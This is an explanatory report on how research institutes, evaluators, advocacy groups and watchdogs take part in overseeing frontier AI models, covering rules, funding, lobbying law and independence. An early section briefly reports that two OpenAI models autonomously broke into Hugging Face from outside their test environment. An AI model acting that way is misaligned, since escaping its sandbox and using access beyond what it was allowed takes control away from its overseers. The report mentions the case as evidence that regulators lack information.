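# How independent policy organisations take part in the oversight of frontier AI models

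## What is overseen, by whom, and which outside organisations take part

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the most advanced models now behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Oversight of these models covers setting rules for their developers, checking what the models can do and whether developers follow the rules, and acting on breaches. Governments hold the legal power to do this, and a handful of companies control the models. Policy organisations are the research institutes, charities, advocacy groups and non-profit evaluators, independent of both, that try to shape oversight or carry out some of it. The term excludes trade associations, which lobby on the same rules but represent the companies.

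Legislators use the amount of computation that went into training as a proxy for a model's capability, because a list of the most capable models would be out of date within months. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, sets out the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. Its AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, can also extend those duties to a smaller model by designating it a systemic risk.

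Under this proxy, whether a law applies to a model can depend on a number that only its developer knows. The Washington think tank CSIS compared nine sets of frontier rules, and its *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) counts three models above 10²⁶ as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The count relies on estimates by the research group Epoch AI and includes no Anthropic or Google model, most likely because those companies do not publish the figure.

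### Why outsiders have a role

The same is true of much else that an overseer would want to know. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, much of the best information about what drives AI progress stays inside the companies. A case from July 2026 lends this some support. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had autonomously broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from outside their test environment. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post.

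Government oversight bodies are also short of staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, has about $15 million this year, a third of it from a loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The European Commission's AI Office in Brussels employs more than 140 people, with a little over 40 in its safety unit. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen gave those figures in a parliamentary answer, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

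Some of the loudest complaints about limited government capacity come from organisations that supply the missing expertise, which is a reason to discount them a little. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls expertise and staffing in key institutions "uncomfortably scarce", and GovAI trains people for those posts. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI at $67–155 million a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP) considers $15 million too little for the tasks the White House has assigned. But politicians with no such stake agree. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, offered an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. FedScoop reported that the committee's senior Democrat would have voted for it.

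More money would not be enough, because a government can also withhold its findings. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. The testing continues, but the public no longer sees the results. Senator Budd urged the White House in a letter to allow publication where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). An evaluator that is free to publish therefore has something to add even where the government tests more thoroughly.

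The shortage of government staff does not mean that outside organisations can do the whole job. They lack access too, and an evaluator inside a company works on terms the company has accepted. They are also unelected and cannot compel anyone to do anything. But the shortage does suggest that officials will use good outside work when it reaches them in time. GovAI reports a growing number of requests for expert input, both from government bodies and from AI companies drafting their own safety policies. The expected delay in federal action is another reason to involve outside organisations. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, an assessment for RAND by Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), reports a low perceived likelihood of comprehensive federal measures within five to ten years and suggests that decision-makers concentrate on promising steps that need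 no federal involvement. That is a perception, and events in Washington have moved quickly since the spring of 2026, but it explains why many groups work through states and companies.

### The rules in December 2026

Binding rules from the EU and California already apply to frontier developers. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. US federal and British testing arrangements are voluntary.

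In the EU, developers' duties took effect a year before the AI Office could enforce them. During that year the Office held what the European Commission (2026) calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, and it still prefers to start with them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes formal powers that escalate from demanding documents, to evaluating a model directly, to ordering changes or withdrawal. The Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because the 29th was a Saturday.

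CSIS says California's SB 53 applies from January 2027, but Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and an ordinary California statute takes effect on the following 1 January, which would be 1 January 2026. In Illinois, whistleblower and disclosure rules take effect first, and the main safety duties follow a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine says developers there must report incidents within 72 hours, while CSIS says 15 days, though both give 24 hours where lives are in imminent danger. Anyone relying on the deadline would need to check the statute.

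President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asks developers for up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models. The order states that it imposes no licensing requirement, and a classified benchmark determines which models qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without seeing the framework, outside organisations can hardly check whether companies follow it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence.

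CAISI has separate testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on model versions with safeguards reduced or removed (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Although this testing is voluntary, the government can still restrict access to models. On 12 June it used export controls to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, CAISI's tests had little influence on that decision.

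| Rules | Main requirements | Who enforces them | From when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All developers: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content. Most advanced models: also evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | AI Office; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; power to order withdrawal | Duties: 2 August 2025. Enforcement: 2 August 2026 | European Commission; Christoph |
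| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, transparency reports on new models, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Attorney general | 1 January 2026 | CSIS, except the date |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as California, with incident reports within 72 hours and no whistleblower rules | Attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million after that | 1 January 2027 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
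| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California, plus yearly independent audits and an anonymous internal reporting channel | Attorney general, with the state emergency agency as administrator; same penalties as New York | Disclosure and whistleblower rules: 1 January 2027. Framework and audits: 1 January 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| US federal arrangements | Nothing compulsory; early access and testing by agreement | Nobody; CAISI and security agencies run the tests | Current CAISI agreements: May 2026. Executive order: 2 June 2026 | Edwards; Tom's Hardware |
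| United Kingdom | Testing of models by the AI Security Institute | The institute has no direct regulatory powers | Institute founded in 2023 | Transformer |

These rules give outside evaluators a limited role. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, proposed that independent experts test models. Draft laws in California and New York included this requirement, but legislators removed it, so developers there need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an annual audit. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can show that they comply with the AI Act, does call for external evaluation. However, CSIS notes that a developer can avoid this by showing either that its model is similar to one already considered safe or that it could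 not find suitable experts.

Organisations can also take part in EU oversight in other ways. Any person or body can file a complaint through a tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and a panel of 60 independent scientists supports enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, as one of its two co-chairs in November 2026.

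### The kinds of organisation

It is easier to sort policy organisations by what they do than by what they believe, though several do more than one thing.

Research institutes produce analysis and train people. GovAI, founded ten years ago, describes its mission as helping decision-makers "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI". RAND, a far larger and older non-profit, aims to improve policy and decision-making through research. The analysis can be quite technical. In a December 2025 report for GovAI, for example, Luca Righetti tried to estimate risk from the results of biological capability tests. If AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or 12,000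 additional expected deaths a year. Eleven reviewers arrived at similar medians, with high uncertainty. Officials cannot get such an estimate from a test score alone, but it is uncertain enough that they still need to use a good deal of judgement.

Evaluators test models or review a developer's evidence about risk. METR measures what AI systems can do with little human help and whether those abilities could lead to catastrophe. SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, examines whether models give useful help with dangerous biology. Both say they measure models so that others have better evidence for their decisions. Some non-profits instead develop evaluation methods. OpenMined, for example, has a research agreement with CAISI on evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential.

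Advocacy groups that favour stricter rules campaign for particular bills that would impose binding duties. Encode, which began as a youth movement, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group, both say they defend the public interest in how AI develops. Their European counterparts are currently more concerned with enforcement. Uuk summarises an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to use all of the AI Office's powers, including fines and removal from the market. These groups also want officials to be able to check what developers declare about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

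Digital-rights and consumer groups usually focus on different harms. Access Now defends the digital rights of people and communities at risk, and Public Citizen represents consumers against corporate power. Whether frontier law covers their concerns depends heavily on the jurisdiction. The EU Code covers threats to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation. The three American state laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine summarises them, treat a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or badly injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Discrimination and surveillance mostly fall outside that definition, so a consumer group may reasonably decide that a frontier bill is not worth its time.

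Company watchdogs hold developers to their own promises and to accepted good practice, usually by publishing grades. The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index. The 2025 edition found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The Midas Project tracks whether companies have kept the safety commitments they signed in Seoul in 2024, and SaferAI rates their risk management. These categories are loose. The Future of Life Institute, for example, also campaigns and publishes Uuk's newsletter.

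Think tanks that favour lighter rules include the Cato Institute, which promotes individual liberty and free markets, and the R Street Institute, which argues for limited, effective government. They worry about the power that oversight gives officials, even under voluntary schemes. The June executive order gives agencies a role in choosing which partners get a new model first. Juan Londoño of Cato warned that such moves could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute with the company, which lends the objection some support. The objection does not settle how much oversight there should be, but supporters of stricter rules need to answer it, because the discretion they want regulators to have would also pass to unfriendly ones.

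CSIS notes that many of the same civil society organisations worked on both the EU Code and the American state bills, in some cases with money from the same philanthropies. Some individuals were also involved in both, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the Code. All nine frameworks that CSIS compared require a safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Some of that agreement presumably reflects the overlap in people, so it is weaker evidence that the measures are right than nine independent decisions would be.

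### RAND's study of non-governmental roles

Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, ask what business and civil society can do about AI risks that governments alone are unlikely to manage in time. RAND published the study on 24 June 2026 and labelled its findings as early. The researchers made a targeted review of the literature, interviewed practitioners in business and civil society, and observed five RAND-designed tabletop exercises, in which players act as decision-makers in an invented crisis. Girven has described a RAND series of such exercises on crises involving artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work). The series ran 52 two-hour sessions on nine scenarios and totalled more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players a session.

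Cibralic and colleagues derive three roles from this material. The first is managing technical and operational risk, which falls to the companies that build and deploy AI. The largest should have a separate risk function, formal routes for escalating concerns, and safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A smaller firm can begin with a named executive, an inventory of its AI uses and a way for a human to override consequential decisions. The second role is shaping incentives, which falls to major purchasers, investors, insurers and industry consortia. They can write safety criteria into procurement and due diligence. The third is supporting social stability and public trust. Employers, unions, philanthropies, professional bodies and community organisations would plan for changes in work, strengthen local resilience and give people credible information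 about AI.

A method like this can show which actions informed people consider useful and feasible, but not whether any of them lowers risk, since nobody compared companies or communities that took the steps with others that did not. The exercises are also RAND's own, so the choice of scenarios may have shaped what looked important. The framework fits policy organisations loosely, since its main takeaways include no task specifically for think tanks, evaluators or advocacy groups, and most of the concrete steps are for businesses. Its practical value to such groups probably lies in the market role. An insurer or a large purchaser that wants safety criteria needs a source for them, and an evaluator's findings or a watchdog's ratings are plausible ones.

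### The order of the work

A policy organisation's tasks come in roughly this order: secure funds, shape the rule, help apply it, check the companies, apply pressure, and measure the result. In Illinois, for example, a group that wanted the audit duty needed paid staff before the legislative session opened. Until January 2028, the useful questions are practical, such as who is competent to audit a frontier developer and which financial ties should disqualify an auditor. Watchdogs can then compare the first published audits with company conduct, and campaigners can press companies about them. The duty's effect can be measured only after that.

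The stages overlap, and a later one can reopen an earlier one. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own rules only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous. Congress could still override the state law entirely before the first audit, and a group that had spent its whole budget on getting the bill passed would have no staff left to work on the federal legislation.

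## Paying for the work and staying independent

A group that plans to work on a state bill this year and a federal one next year needs money it can legally spend on lobbying. In the United States, whether it can get that money depends on its legal form and on who is willing to fund it. Both also affect how much others can trust what the group says.

### Choosing a legal form

Most American policy organisations begin as 501(c)(3)s, charities named after a section of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but the charity may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit, and according to the Congressional Research Service (2024) it may also campaign in elections as long as that is not its primary activity. Its donors get no deduction. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited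 sums to influence elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

Super PACs disclose the most about their donors, whom they must report to the Federal Election Commission. Charities and 501(c)(4)s file yearly returns, but the public copies generally leave out donors' names (Congressional Research Service, 2010). Since 2020, 501(c)(4)s have not had to give those names to the tax authority either. A donor who wants to stay anonymous can therefore give to a 501(c)(4) that funds a super PAC, and the super PAC's filing will name only the 501(c)(4).

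Groups often combine legal forms. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for stricter AI rules, has three linked super PACs, one supporting Republicans, one supporting Democrats and one bipartisan, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

The EU regulates lobbying through disclosure and doesn't limit how much an organisation can do, though the charity law of the organisation's own country may. An organisation has to join the EU's Transparency Register before its staff can meet commissioners or senior officials. A non-commercial body on the register must name any donor who gives more than €10,000 and supplies more than a tenth of its budget.

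### How much a charity may lobby

By default, US law requires lobbying to be an insubstantial part of a charity's activities but doesn't set a numerical limit. Most charities can choose a clearer test under section 501(h) of the tax code by filing the one-page Form 5768. This test sets a dollar limit based on the charity's annual spending on its exempt purpose. *Measuring lobbying activity*, from the US tax authority (the IRS), gives the current rates. The calculation for a charity that spends $2 million a year is as follows.

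| Part of yearly spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total: $2 million | | $250,000 |

Political Law Briefing (2026) confirms that appeals to the public may use at most a quarter of that $250,000 total, or $62,500.

Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (2021) defines the two kinds of spending. Direct lobbying means telling a legislator the group's view of specific legislation. Grassroots lobbying means telling the public that view and adding a call to action, such as a request to ring a senator. Since both definitions cover only communication about specific legislation, much of a policy organisation's work falls outside them. A study of how auditors could examine a frontier developer does not normally count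 as lobbying, and neither does advice to an agency on applying existing law.

A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit owes a 25% tax on the excess, so one with a $250,000 limit that spends $300,000 would pay $12,500. A charity that lobbies too much over a four-year period can also lose its tax exemption. The default test is riskier for individuals. If a charity loses its exemption under that test, it owes 5% of that year's lobbying costs, and managers who knowingly approved the spending may owe another 5%, according to separate IRS guidance.

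As a share of spending, the 501(h) limit is tightest for large charities. It stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A charity that spends $100 million a year may use only 1% of it for lobbying, compared with 12.5% for one that spends $2 million. A large group that wants to spend more on lobbying can stay with the default test and accept its vagueness, or set up a separate 501(c)(4) and find donors who will give to it without a tax deduction.

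### Who pays

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work is probably Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, created it. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money does the most good. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Coefficient Giving's spending on alignment-focused safety research at $336 million. That figure covers research, so it does not show how much reached policy organisations.

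Some recipients depend almost entirely on Coefficient. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every gift of $70,000 or more to the organisation, whose estimates CSIS used to count frontier models. Coefficient's grants between June 2022 and October 2026 total about $47.8 million, roughly 96% of all the donations listed with an amount. One grant in October 2026 accounts for $22.7 million of that total.

The Future of Life Institute has its own endowment. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens then worth about $665 million on paper. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile account in a student newspaper, names the institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders of Encode. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances much of that fund's giving and led Anthropic's first large investment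 round.

AI company staff could soon outspend all of these donors. Anthropic listed its shares this autumn at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the same pledge at $37.8 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch estimates that other employees may have pledged shares worth about $23 billion and that the company's matching gifts could add $53 billion. Much of this will go to causes other than AI policy, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring. But even 1% of the other employees' pledges and the matching gifts would be about $760 million. By comparison, METR, one of the best-funded evaluators, raised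 commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

AI companies pay for some of this work directly. Epoch AI, for example, has done paid projects for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Much larger sums go into politics. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter AI rules, has $125 million from donors who include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

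Some digital-rights groups and some think tanks that favour lighter rules also take company money. Google's published list of outside groups it supports has included the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Cato Institute, though the list gives no amounts. Public Citizen, by contrast, takes no corporate money, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has accepted none since 2022, according to a statement that Longterm Wiki quotes.

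### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February 2026. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, had recently founded the group to oppose Leading the Future. A second $20 million followed on 21 July.

Reports differ on how much of Public First Action's money came from Anthropic. The group said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given only $20 million by then. Scripps News later attributed half of the $80 million to Anthropic, probably because it counted Anthropic's second $20 million gift, made in July, but left that gift out of the total. If the gift is counted in both figures, Anthropic gave $40 million out of at least $100 million, or no more than 40%.

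Anthropic also took five months to say publicly what the group could do with the money. The February announcement mentioned public education and support for safeguards but no ban on election spending, and the press took the donation to be election money. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) and the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) both said the company would back candidates. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) stated that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate. That ban may have applied from the start.

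Even a strict bar on spending a gift on elections has a limited effect, because a gift that covers policy work leaves more of other donors' money free for elections. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to the super PAC that supports Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Other donors had given the group about $60 million by the end of June, so it could have made the transfer without using Anthropic's gift.

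The bar also covers only these two gifts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the group's bipartisan super PAC. The company gave $900,000 to Democratic Party committees and turnout efforts in California days before the November election, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026).

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats gifts like Anthropic's as part of the same problem as Leading the Future. It counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms, and argues that donors with such a clear stake in the rules drown out everyone else. Anthropic says in its defence that the policies it supports would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. That is partly true, since its July proposals include civil penalties and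 a government power to block dangerous models, both of which would apply to Anthropic. But the proposals also include tighter controls on chip exports and action against rivals that train their own systems on a model's outputs. Those measures would help Anthropic commercially whether or not they improved safety.

The gap in funds supports the counterweight argument. At the end of June, Leading the Future held $31.5 million, while the three super PACs linked to Public First Action together held about $2.1 million. Colin McGlynn of the advocacy group Demand Progress Action would rather none of these PACs existed but prefers to have some money on the side of regulation, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. This is a reasonable case for accepting the gift, but it does not make the recipient independent of the donor. A legislator who hears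 from Public First Action about export controls ought to know who paid for much of its policy work.

### The capture argument

Capture occurs when an overseer comes to favour the interests of those it oversees. People usually use the term for regulators, but critics now apply it to outside groups as well. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that humanists should lead the opposition because effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) adds that the movement's money increasingly goes to its own members.

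If a funder's wealth is partly in shares of an AI company, its grant budget grows with the company's value. A campaign to halt AI development threatens that value in a way that a call for better testing mostly does not. Over time, groups that ask for better testing may therefore find money more easily, even if everyone involved is sincere and nobody gives an instruction to favour them.

Several facts fit this account. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer reported that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which wants to halt frontier development, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of withholding funds to serve Anthropic's interests. Transformer disclosed in the same article that it gets most of its own funding from Coefficient.

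Moskovitz has replied that the Anthropic shares are entirely in a foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, added that the shares did not go to Coefficient. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* gives both replies and a Forbes estimate that the holding is at most 0.8% of Anthropic. The replies answer the charge of personal enrichment, but the capture argument is about budgets. At the listing valuation, 0.8% of Anthropic would be worth $12 billion, more than Coefficient has directed in its history. The incentive remains if that money goes to the same causes.

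A better reply to Elmore's accusation is that Coefficient's predecessor paid for AI safety work before Anthropic existed, so the shares cannot explain why that funding began. A funder can also turn down PauseAI because it doubts that the strategy will work, and Elmore does not distinguish that reason from a commercial one.

In September 2026, the Substack author Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic stake ultimately pays for METR, which assesses Anthropic's models. Protos repeated the claim without checking it. METR's list of supporters does not include Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, but it does include pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, without naming the funds' own donors. The list therefore provides no evidence of a direct link, though an indirect one through these funds is possible.

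Critics in government make nearly the opposite complaint. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has described organisations with ties to effective altruism as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The same funding could make organisations too friendly to the companies in some ways and too hard on them in others, but both can hardly be its main effect. Leaders of the movement told AFP that people misunderstand its unusual ideas and that it has no leader or spokesperson. That does little to answer Williams, since shared funders can shape a movement without a leader.

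The dispute began well before the current boom in donations. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a charity that had received Open Philanthropy money, was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) took the story as evidence of policies that favour Silicon Valley. Later that month President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Politico then reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped to draft the order. Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois now use the same threshold. The episode is good evidence that the network had influence, but weaker evidence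 of capture, because the order added duties for the largest developers.

### Too much money in too few groups

In July 2026, Leicht's *The Flood* raised a different worry about the same donors. Only a handful of safety groups in Washington have a lobbying arm, a reputable super PAC and contacts in Congress. New donors choose these groups because they have few alternatives, and the money makes the groups more attractive to the next donor. Yet the groups are already committed to particular allies and tactics. Leicht's example is Americans for Responsible Innovation, part of the Public First network, which ran advertisements against a federal bill that would have combined stronger national rules with preemption of state laws. A donor or politician who supported that compromise had no comparable group to turn to. Leicht, who admits liking the bill, wants people to found more groups with different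 strategies before the Anthropic money arrives.

The argument for concentrating funding is that the side with less money can least afford to divide it. Several small groups that disagree with one another might each be too weak to defend a legislator whom Leading the Future attacks. Even so, the field has begun to broaden somewhat. Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC with support from technology workers, reported nearly $400,000 at the end of June. Berger sees "a great deal of room for other organizations and approaches" and does not expect Coefficient to dominate overwhelmingly.

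Tax law makes Leicht's remedy harder to carry out than it sounds. The staff pledges are charitable, so most of the shares will go to charities. A charity that has chosen the 501(h) test may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, and any other charity must keep its lobbying insubstantial. New political groups need money that donors give without a tax deduction, and the matching scheme does not increase that money. More groups would not satisfy Williams either, because organisations funded by Anthropic shares might disagree about tactics and still have a common interest in the share price.

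### Safeguards

METR has one of the strictest rules on payment. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from staff of frontier developers or at their direction. The staff rule used to be looser. Writing as METR's head in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes said it was open to gifts from individual employees, excluding senior decision-makers, if they made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule excludes METR from what may become the largest source of money in the field. It also addresses a problem Karnofsky has acknowledged, that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might review the company.

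Other organisations accept company money on conditions. FAR.AI limits revenue from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its total, according to *We are committed to transparency*. FAR.AI says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish, but it does sign confidentiality agreements that often prevent it from discussing tests of unreleased models. Epoch AI sets no such cap, but it seeks full editorial independence over anything publishable and lists its larger contracts. Epoch also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that gains would come when its work matters most. This is defensible for a group that publishes data and does not lobby, but it would be hard to justify for an auditor of AI companies.

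| Safeguard | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing company payment | METR | Free use of company models, which METR needs for its tests |
| Capping company payment | FAR.AI, at 10% of revenue | Results that confidentiality agreements keep private |
| Publishing donors | Epoch AI, with dates and sums | Dependence on a single donor |
| Barring shareholdings | Anthropic's safety policy, which requires outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company | Shares that the reviewer's funders own |
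| Recusal | Transformer, whose reporters may not cover a company where a spouse works | Conflicts that the whole organisation shares |
| Funder diversity | METR, with foundations, individuals and two government bodies | Funders who hold the same shares or opinions |

The recusal rule comes from Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*. None of these safeguards covers future jobs, and a researcher who hopes to join a company next year has some reason to soften criticism of it now. GovAI advises both governments and AI companies, and people who completed its programmes in 2025 went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.

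### Judging a group's independence

Five questions give a fair idea of how independent a group is, whether it is a safety charity, a digital-rights group or a free-market think tank.

1. What share of its income comes from the largest funder, and could the group survive losing it?
2. Do its funders, leaders or staff own shares in a company whose interests its work affects?
3. Can a funder or a company stop it from publishing?
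4. Has it ever published or campaigned for something that a major funder would dislike?
5. Does it disclose its remaining conflicts in the work itself, where readers will see them?

The fourth question is usually the most informative, because a record is harder to fake than a policy. But a group that has never gone against a funder may agree with it, so an empty record is a reason to look more closely at the other answers. Epoch AI does badly on the first two questions and well on the third, and it discloses enough for anyone to work that out. METR seems to do better on the first, judging by its list of funders, but the list gives no amounts, so an outsider cannot calculate its largest donor's share.

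## Getting a state law passed

A policy organisation cannot introduce a bill, so a campaign for a state law begins by finding a legislator who will. In California that was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The legislature passed his SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. His narrower bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

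### What a bill sponsor does

In California a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs it. (In New York and Illinois, "sponsor" means the legislator.) A Californian sponsor typically proposes the idea or a first draft, works on the wording with the author's staff, finds witnesses, collects letters of support and counts likely votes. Most of this is direct lobbying, so a charity has to keep it within its legal lobbying limit. The author decides which amendments to accept. A sponsor that dislikes them can stop backing the bill but cannot withdraw it.

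Three organisations sponsored SB 53: Encode; Secure AI Project, a non-profit that works on AI safety legislation; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. They had different reasons to take part. Encode and Secure AI Project stressed safety disclosures, while Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action devoted much of her public statement to CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

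The timing also helped. The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 when the bill dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute. In June 2025, an expert group that Newsom had appointed after his veto published its final report. Wiener added transparency rules based on that report in early July, so the rules reached their first committee while the report was still recent.

Encode AI (2025) launched the expanded bill with endorsements from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and from two technology founders, whose support made it harder to claim that the whole industry opposed the bill. The official list of supporters grew from 40 entries in July to 56 in September. The new names included Anthropic, the state labour federation and several parents' and youth groups. Encode appears three times on each list, under slightly different names.

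Before a hearing, committee staff write an analysis that explains the bill, summarises the arguments and often recommends amendments. Busy members may read little else, so organisations need to send their letters in time for staff to use them. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, reproduced a long letter from Secure AI Project and its allies. The letter matched the bill's main duties to four recommendations in the expert report. The analysis gave even more space to the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations, which used the same report to argue that the bill was poorly targeted.

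A committee can also strengthen a bill. This one persuaded Wiener to add yearly outside audits from 2030 and a scale of penalties, neither of which was in the bill when its sponsors launched it.

The hardest bargaining comes late. Wiener's last major amendments are dated 5 September. When the committee took up the bill again on 11 September, it noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. A sponsor that has not decided in advance which cuts it can accept will have only days to do so.

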